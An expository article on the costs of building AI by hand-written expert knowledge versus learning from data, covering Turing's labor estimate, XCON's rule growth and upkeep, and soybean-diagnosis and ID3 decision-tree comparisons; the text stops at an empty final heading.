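# Trading Human Knowledge Engineering for Computing Power in AI

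## Two ways to build an AI system, and how to count what each costs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds programs for tasks that people need knowledge or judgment to do, such as diagnosing an illness or playing chess. To give a program this knowledge, its builders can ask experts what they know and write it down in a form a computer can apply, or they can collect examples and let an algorithm adjust the program until it handles them well. According to Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, programming by hand dominated the field from the 1960s until the mid-1980s. Learning from examples produced most of the well-known systems of the 2020s, including chatbots.

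People usually describe the choice as a trade: hand-written knowledge takes a lot of expert time and hardly any computing power, and learning takes the reverse. Checking that description requires measuring all the quantities involved, but writers on AI often report only one.

### One task, two programs

As a toy example with made-up numbers, suppose a hospital wants a program that flags patients who may have pneumonia. To build it by hand, a programmer interviews a lung specialist, who explains that a fever, fast breathing and a crackling sound in the chest together usually mean pneumonia. The programmer turns this into a rule: IF the temperature is above 38.5 °C AND the patient takes more than 24 breaths a minute AND the chest crackles, THEN flag pneumonia. The specialist then remembers that old people with pneumonia often have no fever, so the programmer adds another rule, and later more.

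The program also needs an inference engine, a general procedure for applying rules. It compares the facts about one patient with the IF part of every rule, adds the conclusion of any matching rule to the list of facts, and goes round again, because a new fact may set off a further rule. Programs that work this way from a store of specialists' rules are expert systems. Their designers took the layout from psychology, as Dhar explains in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023): the rules stand in for a person's long-term memory and the facts of the present case for short-term memory. Knowledge engineering is the work of getting knowledge from experts and writing it into a program as rules, facts or hand-designed features. (A feature is a measurement that somebody has decided the program should look at, like the breathing rate here.)

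A learned system for the same job starts from records. Say the hospital has 1,000 old cases, each with the patient's temperature on arrival and the doctors' final diagnosis. An algorithm tries every cutoff from 36.0 to 41.0 °C in steps of 0.1 °C, counts how many patients each would misclassify, and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. Nobody chooses the cutoff by hand. Modern systems fit billions of numbers instead of one, with algorithms much more efficient than trying every value, but they also work by reducing a measure of error on examples.

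There are 51 cutoffs and 1,000 cases, so the search takes 51,000 comparisons. That is the system's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into building a learned system. Once the algorithm chooses a cutoff, classifying a new patient takes one comparison. That is the system's run-time compute, the number of operations a finished system uses each time it does its task. The rule program has no training compute, and its run-time compute is a few comparisons per patient.

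Run-time compute hardly matters in toy systems like these, but it can determine whether a large system succeeds. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on a practice computer network called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. No model in its tests finished the exercise until the institute allowed it a budget of at least 30 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

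Building the rule program takes specialists' and engineers' time. In 1986 the computer scientist Quinlan wrote that interviewing a specialist typically yielded a few rules per person per day, while a system for a complex task might need hundreds or even thousands of rules. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of expert systems, had already called the difficulty and cost of getting experts' knowledge into explicit form the "bottleneck", and it became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. At three rules a day, 1,000 rules take 333 working days, or well over a year in which both a specialist and an engineer are busy. That seems bearable for one valuable program, but Quinlan objected to the pace because demand for expert systems was growing and each new one meant starting the interviews again. Dhar describes collaborations that could run for years or even decades and systems that became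 brittle as they grew.

### Turing's sixty workers

Long before anyone built an expert system, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated how much labor it would take to program a machine to play the imitation game well. In this game, which he proposed and which is now better known as the Turing test, an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which.

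Turing first estimated how much storage a machine would need to play the imitation game. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned toward the low end and supposed that most of the capacity holds visual impressions, so he thought 10⁹ digits ought to be enough, "at any rate against a blind man". By his reckoning, the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica holds twice that. He did not expect speed to be a problem, because the parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, and concluded that about sixty workers might finish the program in fifty years.

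Writing a billion digits at a thousand a day takes a million days. Sixty workers over fifty years make 3,000 person-years, so each would have to work 333 days a year. At a more ordinary 250 days a year, the work takes 4,000 person-years and needs eighty workers. Turing also assumed that nothing went into the wastepaper basket. Muggleton remarks that Turing must have known better, having worked on the early ACE computer and seen how much program code is thrown away during debugging. If half of what the workers wrote were thrown away, the 4,000 person-years would become 8,000.

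The labor in this estimate is proportional to the size of the program, so its accuracy depends on the guess about size. A program of 10⁷ digits, which Turing thought a machine of his day could practicably store, would take 40 person-years. One of 10¹⁵ digits, his upper figure for the brain, would take four billion. Muggleton mistakes the units when he credits Turing with foreseeing a gigabyte of storage, since 10⁹ binary digits are only 125 megabytes.

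Turing wrote of his own figure that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that its program would be short. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's. One full-time teacher working for twenty years is 20 person-years, compared with 4,000 for writing everything by hand.

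Turing acknowledged that this left out some of the work. An experimenter could not expect to find a good child machine on the first attempt, and would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection, but expected it to be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. Still, a hundred attempts at 20 person-years each would take half of the 4,000 person-years. The labor saved depends on how many attempts the experimenter needs and whether each one requires a full education.

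Turing also observed that if a teacher communicates only by reward and punishment, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. By his figures, filling 10⁹ digits with signals worth one digit each takes a billion signals. A teacher who gives one every ten seconds through an eight-hour day gives 2,880, which is only about three times faster than typing in a thousand digits of program a day. He therefore wanted other channels as well, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give the machine orders and facts.

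Muggleton takes this as a recommendation to combine learning with logic and background knowledge, and argues that Turing saw inevitable limits both in programming everything and in learning from a blank start. This reading fits Muggleton's specialty, learning with logical rules. Turing was less definite in the 1950 text, at least about how much to build in. He wrote that opinions may vary on how complex the child machine should be. He clearly turned to learning because of the labor of programming, but he gave no estimate of the computing that the machine's education would take.

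### Four costs

Turing's sixty workers account for one cost, the labor of writing the program. A fair comparison of two systems needs four.

The human labor of building an expert system covers interviewing experts and writing rules. For a learned system, it covers designing the algorithm and features and running experiments, including those that fail and are discarded. Person-years are a natural unit for this labor.

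Maintenance labor begins when the system goes into use. As facts and specialists' opinions change, somebody has to revise the rules without breaking others. Muggleton blames the cost of keeping experts involved in both development and maintenance for stifling the expert-systems movement. Learned systems need a different kind of maintenance. A maintainer who finds a mistake in a rule program can look for the rule that caused it, but the knowledge in a neural network (a learned system made of many simple connected units) is, in Dhar's word, "smeared" across the strengths of its connections. The usual repair is to collect more examples and train again, so part of the maintenance requires computing power. Turing saw the reason for this in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it.

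For a learned system, compute to build is mostly training compute, and should include failed runs. For a rule system, it is the small amount of computing that programmers use for testing. Compute to run is the compute for one use multiplied by the number of uses, so it is the only one of the four that depends directly on how popular the system becomes.

### The equal-performance curve

Comparing the costs of two systems is useful only if they do the job equally well. An equal-performance curve shows all the combinations of labor and compute that reach the same performance on a task. Economists draw this curve for factories, with labor and capital on the axes, and call it an isoquant. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Firm’s Cost-Minimization Problem* shows three isoquants, for outputs of one, two and four units. Curves further from the origin represent more output. No two curves cross, because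 the same inputs would then yield two different outputs. They bend in toward the origin because a firm generally produces more with a mix of inputs than with a lot of one and very little of the other.

Programs that play board games give a real case in which knowledge replaces compute. Such a program can look many moves ahead, which uses run-time compute, or it can contain knowledge about which positions are good. With perfect knowledge it would not need to search, and with exhaustive search it would not need the knowledge. Neither extreme is feasible for an interesting game, according to *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (1997), so the trade-off settles somewhere in the middle, and the paper backs its trade-off graph with experiments on chess, Othello and checkers. Whole AI projects may not behave so smoothly. A team may have two quite different designs to choose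 from and nothing workable in between, in which case the curve shrinks to a pair of points. (Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with a number, the elasticity of substitution.)

Which point is cheapest depends on prices. Let *L* be the labor in person-years, *K* the compute in operations, *w* the cost of a person-year in dollars and *p* the number of operations that a dollar buys. The bill is then

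cost = *w* × *L* + *K* / *p*

When a dollar buys more operations, the second term shrinks, and the cheapest point moves toward more compute and less labor. Higher wages move it the same way. If wages and the price of compute both double, every total cost doubles and the ranking stays the same, so the ranking depends on the price of labor relative to compute.

Take two invented systems that perform equally well. System A consists of hand-written rules and took 50 person-years and 10¹² operations to build. System B is a learned system and took 2 person-years and 10²⁰ operations. At $200,000 a person-year, System A's labor costs $10 million and System B's $400,000, a saving of $9.6 million. System B is cheaper overall when its compute costs less than that saving (System A's own compute is too small to matter). The break-even point is

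10²⁰ / *p* = 9,600,000, so *p* ≈ 1.04 × 10¹³ operations per dollar.

| Operations per dollar | Total cost of System A | Total cost of System B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | $10.0 million | $100.4 million |
| 10¹³ | $10.0 million | $10.4 million |
| 10¹⁴ | $10.0 million | $1.4 million |
| 10¹⁶ | $10.0 million | $0.41 million |

System B needs 100 million times as much compute as System A in every row of the table, including the last, where its total cost is about a twenty-fourth of System A's. Comparing only compute would therefore hide the fact that System B can be cheaper. It can also mislead when nobody can afford 10²⁰ operations. Someone who knows only about System B may then conclude that the task is out of reach, although 50 person-years and a small computer would be enough.

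Building accounts for two of the four costs, and the other two, upkeep and use, can reverse the ranking. Suppose System A takes 5 person-years of upkeep a year and a million operations per use, while System B takes half a person-year of upkeep and 10¹² operations per use. At 10¹³ operations per dollar, where the two cost nearly the same to build, System B saves $900,000 a year in upkeep but costs ten cents more per use. System B is therefore cheaper to maintain and use below nine million uses a year. At a billion uses, its yearly compute bill is $100 million, and the rule-based System A is far cheaper.

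Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This is a quantity, but the rule above needs a price. Sales would have grown just as fast if prices had stayed the same and buyers had spent 2.5 times as much each year. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the best-known argument that methods that use more computation win in the end, depends on the price of computation continuing to fall.

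### Data, and the labor inside it

The 1,000 patient records in the pneumonia example are data, a third input alongside labor and compute. Producing data may itself take labor. If each diagnosis took a doctor fifteen minutes, the records took 250 hours of expert work, far more than the programmer needed from the specialist for the first few rules. The hospital paid for those hours to treat its patients, so the program's builders get them free. If the hospital had instead hired doctors to diagnose 1,000 people for the program, the same 250 hours would count as labor to build. It is safest to list data separately and note who produced it and for what purpose.

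Preparing data can take a lot of human time, which a figure for training compute would not include. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019), a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reports that by some accounts nearly 80% of the time spent developing an AI application goes into finding, linking, cleaning and labeling data. The figure is secondhand and surely varies between projects. The survey's running example is the Moments in Time dataset, which has one million video clips of about three seconds, each with one of roughly 380 labels for what a human observer believes is happening, such as "barking" or "clapping". Watching every clip once takes 833 hours, or five months of full-time work, not counting the time to choose labels.

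Dhar describes how this kind of labor first grew and then seemed to shrink. The learning algorithms that followed expert systems could not use a raw medical scan, so people had to translate it into features such as "inflammation" or "large spots on the liver", which is also knowledge engineering. Accurate labels were slow and costly to get. Later neural networks learned their own features from raw images and text. Dhar rates the curation of data as high for expert systems, medium for the first learned systems, low for these networks and minimal for the large models trained on internet text. The "minimal" rating covers the work of preparing that text, but not the great deal of work people did to write it, mostly for other reasons.

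## XCON, a configuration system built from hand-written rules

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, let customers choose their own parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked an essential part, and others contained parts that would not work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew the diagrams that technicians followed to assemble the machine. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that Digital failed three times to automate this job with conventional programming. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began the fourth attempt in December 1978. The resulting system, which McDermott called R1 and Digital called XCON, became one of the best-known expert systems in industry.

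### Match, choose, fire

The program first configured orders for the VAX-11/780, a computer with about 420 available parts. A typical order contained around 90 of them. McDermott (1980) explains in *R1* that a database holds about eight facts on each part, such as its voltage and size. A working memory holds the current order and whatever the program has worked out so far, and a third store holds the rules. The program applies the rules in cycles, like the pneumonia program, but when several match, it chooses one and carries out, or fires, only that one before matching again.

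One rule is roughly: IF the current subtask is assigning power supplies, AND a module is at a known position in a cabinet, AND there is room for a power supply at that position, AND a power supply is available, THEN put the power supply there. Other rules cover exceptions. For instance, a module called a unibus adaptor also needs a particular voltage regulator.

If an order includes the adaptor and a power supply but no regulator, the general rule matches, and so does a special rule that adds the missing regulator. The program applies special rules before general ones, so it adds the regulator. On the next cycle, another special rule matches and installs the power supply and regulator together. The space is then full, and none of these rules matches. When no other rule in the subtask matches, a rule whose only condition is that the subtask is active fires and closes it.

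Configuring an order took about 1,000 such steps, with an average of three options at each. Trying all the combinations would have been impractical, but the rules almost always picked a step that the program never had to undo. The exception was fitting modules into boxes. In two of 20 sample orders, the program needed three attempts at this, and each failed attempt used about 281 rule firings. People who were new to the job backtracked far more often. The rules replaced search, much as knowledge of good positions does in a chess program.

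### Counting the labor

McDermott spent five or six days learning the task from Digital's staff, read two manuals, and wrote a prototype of about 250 rules in three person-months. It could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but it turned out to have a third. Over the next five months he showed its output to Digital's experts, who pointed out mistakes, and each conversation usually produced several new rules. Meanwhile Digital spent about three person-months collecting facts about parts. By the end of September 1979 the program had about 750 rules.

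Six experts then checked its work on 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest, or about 350 person-hours if all six worked on every order. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and concluded that Digital should start using the program. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott puts the effort up to that point at less than a person-year. That is at least three rules per working day, in line with the few a day that Quinlan gave as typical.

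Digital began using XCON regularly in January 1980. By December it had 12 people working on the program: a manager, three people to collect data on parts, five to maintain and extend the rules, and three to fit the program into the company's procedures. The five rule-writers each needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. Polit, a Digital employee, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over maintenance.

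The table shows how the number of rules grew. The counts for 1979 and 1980 are McDermott's. The 1983 count is less certain. It comes from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned retelling of a review that the program's developers published in 1984. The last count is from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987).

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 (prototype) | 250 |
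| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980 (after a rewrite) | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| November 1983 | 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

Bobrow and colleagues report that Digital and its partners put over 50 person-years into bringing the program to about 3,500 rules. Judging by the table, the program was that size in about 1984, so the figure probably leaves out the later years, when the rule count nearly doubled again. Even so, 50 person-years for some 2,500 additional rules is about one new rule per person per week, compared with three a day at the start.

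### Why upkeep came to dominate

The group also had to revise existing rules. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and Soloway and colleagues report that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 3,100 rules. Revising them would take about four person-years annually at the early pace of three rules a day, and about 62 at the later pace of one a week. The true figure is probably between the two, because revising a rule should often be easier than discovering one.

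Much of this work came from changes to Digital's product line. Whenever the company introduced a new disk drive or cabinet, somebody had to add it to the program. AT&T's telephone-equipment business had the same problem with its own configuration program, which Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) describe in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*. Some of its products changed almost as fast as Digital's. The program stored most of its knowledge as structured descriptions of products instead of rules. A better notation can make each update easier, but it can't reduce the number of product changes.

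The program's job also grew. Of the rules that Digital added to the original program, Bobrow and colleagues attribute somewhat less than 40% to major refinements of its knowledge and another 10% to minor ones that improved the output. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% with tasks outside the original definition, such as floor layout. Some demands were unexpected. Adding missing parts to orders was one of the main reasons for building the program, but in July 1980 a factory manager complained that it always did this. The factory assembled whatever it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it had no use for diagrams of the completed machine. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and the developers had to make the program configure each of those twice.

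Experts assured McDermott that they had told him everything relevant, then remembered further conditions when they saw the program make a mistake. (The British AI researcher Donald Michie's case for learning rules from examples centered on this inability of experts to state their own.) The developers therefore added rules piecemeal, often by copying a faulty rule and giving the copy an extra condition. McDermott saw by 1981 that this produces a convoluted program. He and three colleagues had rewritten R1 in early 1980, which took four person-months and cut the number of rules by a third, and he expected to need more rewrites.

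In 1980 McDermott called refining and extending the rules "quite easy" and found unwanted side effects rare. This was reasonable for a program with 772 rules, in which each subtask involved about eight. But whether a rule fires depends on which other rules match at the same moment. Anyone adding a rule for a new adaptor has to check that it takes precedence over the right general rules and leaves in working memory the facts that later rules need. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor blame the difficulty on programmers, who usually do not specify a rule's function, so a later maintainer has to work it out from the conditions.

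Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. XCON still performed satisfactorily, according to Soloway and colleagues, and the rewrite was meant to make it easier to change. One technique, described by Wright and colleagues, was to divide the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialize in part of the product line, because the whole had become too complex for one person. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while the new version was still under construction, so they could not measure how much labor it saved in use. Today a coding agent might do some of this editing, but somebody would still have to supply the facts about new products.

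### Counting the compute

In McDermott's 20 sample runs, an order averaged 1,056 rule firings and 2.48 minutes of processor time on a PDP-10, one of Digital's large computers. He does not give the machine's speed, but if it ran at about two million instructions per second, a common rating for that model, an order took about 3 × 10⁸ operations, or 280,000 per firing. Most of them presumably went into finding which rules matched.

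The time per order then grew because orders became more complicated and the program began to process incomplete ones twice. In August 1980 Digital moved the program to a VAX, where an order took about 15 minutes, or roughly 10⁹ operations at a million instructions per second. Digital wanted each order to take less than two minutes. Charles Forgy, the main designer of the rule language, had already started to rewrite the rule interpreter in a faster programming language, and tests suggested that the new version would take about a minute and a half per order.

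According to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. Even at 15 minutes each, those orders would have taken one VAX 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years of running day and night. If such a machine cost $300,000 and lasted five years, the processor time was worth about $140,000. Fifty person-years of engineering work come to $3 million at $60,000 each, a guess at the full cost of an engineer in the early 1980s. All 80,000 orders took at most about 8 × 10¹³ operations, which would cost $8 at 10¹³ operations per dollar.

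The usual description of rule-based systems as cheap in computation holds for XCON, by a factor of about 20 at the prices of the time and by far more at today's. Speed was still a practical constraint, and builders of expert systems in the 1980s sometimes had to do extra work to reduce computation. The Dipmeter Advisor, an expert system for oil exploration at the company Schlumberger, had a working prototype in 1980, but Bobrow and colleagues report that it was too slow and unwieldy to use and that its developers did not finish a new version until 1983.

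### Was XCON typical?

Most business expert systems were much smaller than XCON. *Expert systems in UK business*, by d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, updated a 1984 survey for the Alvey Directorate, a British government programme for computing research. It found that a typical project took three person-months to two person-years before maintenance. Companies often built these systems with cheap software for personal computers, and the systems were far easier to maintain than large programs in COBOL, the standard business language. The most experienced teams had 8 to 12 systems in operation.

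The survey covered only about 15 organizations, chosen because they seemed likely to have interesting experience. According to the survey, companies talked more freely about their simplest systems. The results could be biased in either direction, since the companies with the most valuable systems were also the most secretive.

XCON's 50 person-years are at least 25 times the top of the British range, but that range excludes maintenance. R1 had taken less than a person-year when Digital put it to use, so by the survey's measure it was an ordinary project. The rest of the effort came afterwards, because Digital had a large product line that kept changing and enough sales to make it worthwhile to keep the system up to date. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins also suspected that developers cannot simply grow a small system into a large one, and have to design large systems for their size from the start.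 XCON did grow from a small system, and Digital eventually rewrote it.

### Why expert systems declined

Muggleton attributes the decline to the cost of keeping experts involved, which fits the upkeep figures. Skilled labor was also scarce. Polit describes how Digital trained its own staff with a 14-week course and then a nine-month apprenticeship. In *Expert Systems Without Computers*, Doyle (1984) thought that the shortage of knowledge engineers left many worthwhile applications unbuilt, but doubted that programming was the main bottleneck. He recalled a 1980 workshop where two experts arrived with thorough written accounts of what they knew, and each team of knowledge engineers had a working prototype within a couple of days.

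Labor costs alone do not explain why a company would give up a system like XCON. According to the Middlesex page, XCON was estimated to save Digital $25 million a year. That figure is secondhand, but the true savings could be much smaller and still exceed the cost of upkeep, since even 62 person-years of annual maintenance at $60,000 each would cost only $3.7 million. Bobrow and colleagues also judged the maintenance expensive but well worth paying for. High labor costs would have mattered most for systems whose tasks changed as quickly as Digital's products but that brought in much less money.

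Another explanation is brittleness. Doyle observed that an expert system might handle one case perfectly and unexpectedly fail on a closely related one. R1 did this too. After the trial in late 1979, experts accepted all but nine of its next 300 or so configurations. Then Digital extended it to all its American assembly plants, and orders became more complicated. Between May and December 1980, the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. By McDermott's breakdown, about two-fifths of the reports were false alarms or errors in entering the order, so faulty rules or parts data affected roughly one order in four.

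Digital fixed this by adding rules, and Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 XCON configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders. In a task this narrow, people can largely fix brittleness by finding the exceptions and writing them down. But there are many exceptions. On the 20 sample orders, about a third of R1's rules fired every time and another third never fired. Adding rules after each failure is not good enough when the task is open-ended, or when a single rare mistake could be a disaster, as in Doyle's examples of power plants and missile detection.

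Organizational causes probably mattered most for the small systems, which were cheap to build and maintain. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that they suffered from a lack of management commitment, poor organization, secrecy and an exaggerated fear of costs. Inflated expectations did harm as well. According to Bobrow and colleagues, Digital almost canceled R1 three times, because the term "expert system" led people to expect an expert from the first day and the prototype kept making mistakes. In *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the record of a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott of Yale described a deep unease among longer-serving AI researchers amid the commercial bustle. (He was not the McDermott who built R1, though both sat on the panel.)

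An expert system's fate could depend more on its company's fortunes than on its own merits. Digital had $14 billion in annual revenue by 1991 and disappeared in 1998. *Leadership was crucial in the rise and fall of DEC* (Ross, 2004), a review of a book by the company's longtime consultant, explains this mainly through its leaders. Some of the decline in expert systems may also have been a change in what people called them. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins had already met data-processing departments that regarded expert systems as ordinary programming, and AT&T was expanding its configuration program to new products in 1993, several years after the boom.

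## Rules written by people and rules learned from examples

Digital's experts could not list everything they knew about configuring a computer, but they could point to the mistake when McDermott showed them a bad configuration. Some researchers in the 1970s thought that being able to judge cases might be enough, so they had experts do that and used an algorithm to find rules that agreed with the judgments. A few experiments compared this method with writing rules by hand on the same task. The later ones also recorded how long participants took, so they show fairly directly how much labor learning saves.

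### Soybean diseases

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of rules concerns soybean diseases. *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning* (Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen, 1976) described rules that a program learned from diagnosed plants. Ryszard Michalski led a machine-learning group at the University of Illinois, and Barry Jacobsen was a plant pathologist who specialized in soybeans. *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985) recounts the experiment and its results.

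Both methods required people to decide which descriptors to record for each plant. A descriptor is a feature with a list of possible values set in advance. Michalski, Davis and colleagues describe their choices for PLANT/ds, the 1983 version of the system, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*. Each descriptor had to matter for diagnosis, and a grower had to be able to check it in the field without special equipment. They also kept the values coarse, so the condition of the leaves is either normal or abnormal. They settled on 41 descriptors for 17 diseases. The 1976 experiment had 35 descriptors and 19 diseases, by Michie's count.

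For one set of rules, the researchers asked plant pathologists how they make diagnoses and wrote down the answers. In PLANT/ds, these rules give significant signs 80% of the weight and confirming signs 20%. The significant signs of powdery mildew are that the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface. The confirming signs are low rainfall and a temperature that is at least normal. A plant with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves in August, after normal rainfall and temperatures, has all three significant signs and one of the two confirming signs, so the rule scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program scores every disease this way, picks the highest, and lists any other disease within 0.2 of it as an alternative. Downy mildew, which grows on the underside of leaves, scores 0.79 for this plant, so the program lists it too.

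The other set of rules came from a program in Michalski's AQ series, which learned from a few hundred plants with known diagnoses. An AQ program takes one plant with a given disease and looks for general conditions that this plant meets and plants with other diseases do not. It then sets aside every plant that meets those conditions and repeats the process with one of the remaining plants. Some of the resulting rules are not ones a pathologist would suggest. For example, one rule for purple seed stain includes normal plant height and above-normal rainfall among its eight conditions.

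| Source of the figures | Test cases | Pathologists' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 report, according to Michie | 376 | 83%, then 93% after revision | over 99% |
| 1983 report by Michalski and colleagues, first choice correct | 340 | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| The same, correct disease listed | 340 | 96.9% | 100% |

In Michie's account, the learned rules misdiagnosed only one of the 376 test plants. After seeing this, Jacobsen worked hard on his own rules and raised their accuracy from 83% to 93%, then gave up and adopted the machine's rules for his own reference. The 1980 paper on the experiment, reprinted as Michalski and Chilausky (1999), also reports an advantage for learning. It left out four diseases that Michie's version includes, which reduced the training cases from 307 to 290 and the test cases from 376 to 340. The 1983 figures therefore probably come from the same 340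 plants.

The size of the gap depends on the scoring. In 1983 the pathologists' rules failed to rank the right disease first for 96 plants, and the learned rules failed for 8. The gap shrinks to three percentage points if the right disease only has to be on the list, which averaged nearly three diseases per plant for both programs. The pathologists' rules almost always listed the right disease but often failed to rank it above the others. The ranking depends on the 80–20 weights and on how the program combines the signs. The researchers chose both, so some of the errors may come from how they translated the pathologists' knowledge into a program rather than from the knowledge itself.

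Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, point out that the learning program in the 1980 experiment already contained expert knowledge. Strictly, then, the experiment compared expert knowledge plus learning with expert knowledge alone.

The data also had mistakes. Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham tried to reuse them around 1990, and *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992) lists the problems she found. The archived copy recorded 144 plants as having normal stems but also as having fallen over, probably because somebody had swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". Two of the pathologists' rules looked wrong too. The rule for one root rot required low rainfall, but all ten test plants with that disease had grown in high rainfall. For a leaf spot disease, the pathologists' rule contradicted the learned rule. Edwards could not reproduce the published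 results by hand even for simple rules, and suspected that the archived data differed from the data in the original study.

These faults probably don't overturn the result, though they make the exact figures unreliable. Removing the contradictions from the data raised the average identification rate of the pathologists' rules only from 82.9% to 83.0%. The two suspect rules concern 20 of the 340 test plants, or about six percentage points, while the gap in first choices is 26 points. Uhrik's *PLANT/ds Revisited* (1982) found that the program handled incomplete data badly with both sets of rules.

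Neither Michie nor Michalski and colleagues say how many hours each method took. If a pathologist needed ten minutes per plant, diagnosing the 307 training cases would have taken about 51 hours.

### From examples to a decision tree

Most of the commercial programs that learned rules in the 1980s used another algorithm, ID3. Quinlan wrote it after sitting in on a course that Michie taught at Stanford in 1978. He extended a method that the psychologist Earl Hunt had published in the 1960s. ID3 produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a conclusion.

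Take eight plants, of which four have downy mildew and four have something else. ID3 first measures how mixed this group is. If a fraction *p* of the plants has the disease, the measure, called entropy, is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy is 0 when all the plants are alike and 1 when they are split evenly, as here. ID3 then tries each descriptor in turn. Suppose five plants have mildew on their leaves, and four of those have downy mildew. The other three plants have no mildew and some other disease. The first group has an entropy of 0.72 and the second has 0, so the average, weighted by group size, is 5/8 × 0.72 = 0.45. Asking about mildew therefore reduces the entropy by 0.55. Suppose that rainfall splits the plants into two groups of four, with three cases of downy mildew in one group and one case in the other. Each group has an entropy of 0.81, and the reduction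 is only 0.19, so ID3 asks about mildew first.

It then repeats the procedure inside each group that is still mixed. Of the five plants with mildew, one has powdery mildew, and asking which side of the leaf the mildew is on separates it from the other four. Every group is now pure, so the tree is complete. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "IF there is mildew on the leaves AND it is on the lower surface, THEN downy mildew."

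When there are too many examples to handle at once, ID3 builds a tree from a small working set and tests it on the rest. It adds some of the cases the tree gets wrong to the working set, discards the tree, and builds a new one. Michie writes that a hard problem may take 19 or 20 rounds. He admits that discarding the tree shocks people, since a person who has worked out a theory tries to patch it. XCON's developers patched their rules for years because each rule had taken them days. A tree takes so little computation to build that there is no reason to preserve it. With 307 cases and 35 descriptors, choosing a question takes about 11,000 lookups, and a tree ten levels deep needs about 110,000.

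### Skill that experts cannot state

Michie favored learning from examples partly because he believed experts cannot put all of their skill into words. He reported that in tests at his Edinburgh laboratory, the share they could not express grew with the complexity of the skill, and did so "surprisingly soon". He called the results conclusive, though he gives no figures in this paper. Knowledge engineers had assumed that experts could state their rules if given enough time. If Michie was right, more time would not be enough for complex skills. He also argued that experts already know how to teach by example, since masters generally train apprentices with carefully graded examples rather than by reciting rules.

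Quinlan's strongest example was a chess endgame with a king and rook against a king and knight. The task was to decide whether the side with the knight would lose it within three moves, counting both players' moves. Masters take up to half a minute per position and occasionally get it wrong. Quinlan, acting as both expert and programmer, spent months writing the best program he could by conventional means. ID3 then built a decision tree with 84 tests from 715 example positions in 34 seconds on a Cyber 172, a large computer of the 1970s. The tree was as accurate as his program and ran five times faster.

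Even if computer time cost $1,000 an hour, the 34-second run would have cost less than $10, while Quinlan's months of work would have cost thousands. At three million operations a second, a generous guess for that machine, the run took about 10⁸ operations. Learning used very little compute in this case, although people often describe it as the compute-heavy option, and the finished program also needed less compute to run. The 34 seconds do not include the work of choosing the 49 attributes (Michie's word for descriptors) that the tree used, and Michie acknowledges that the tree depended on this work.

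Michie's group also found that a chess master could make no sense of any part of the tree. Such a program would be hard to maintain, and Michie considered it unacceptable for tasks like controlling a nuclear power station. His remedy was to have people divide a large problem into smaller ones and have the computer learn a readable rule for each. WILLARD, a program that forecast severe thunderstorms, had 30 such modules, learned from about 140 examples out of nine million possible situations. On some test cases, its forecasts compared well with those of the American national storm forecasting center. Dividing up the problem therefore used some of the labor that learning from examples had saved.

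### Can experts choose the examples?

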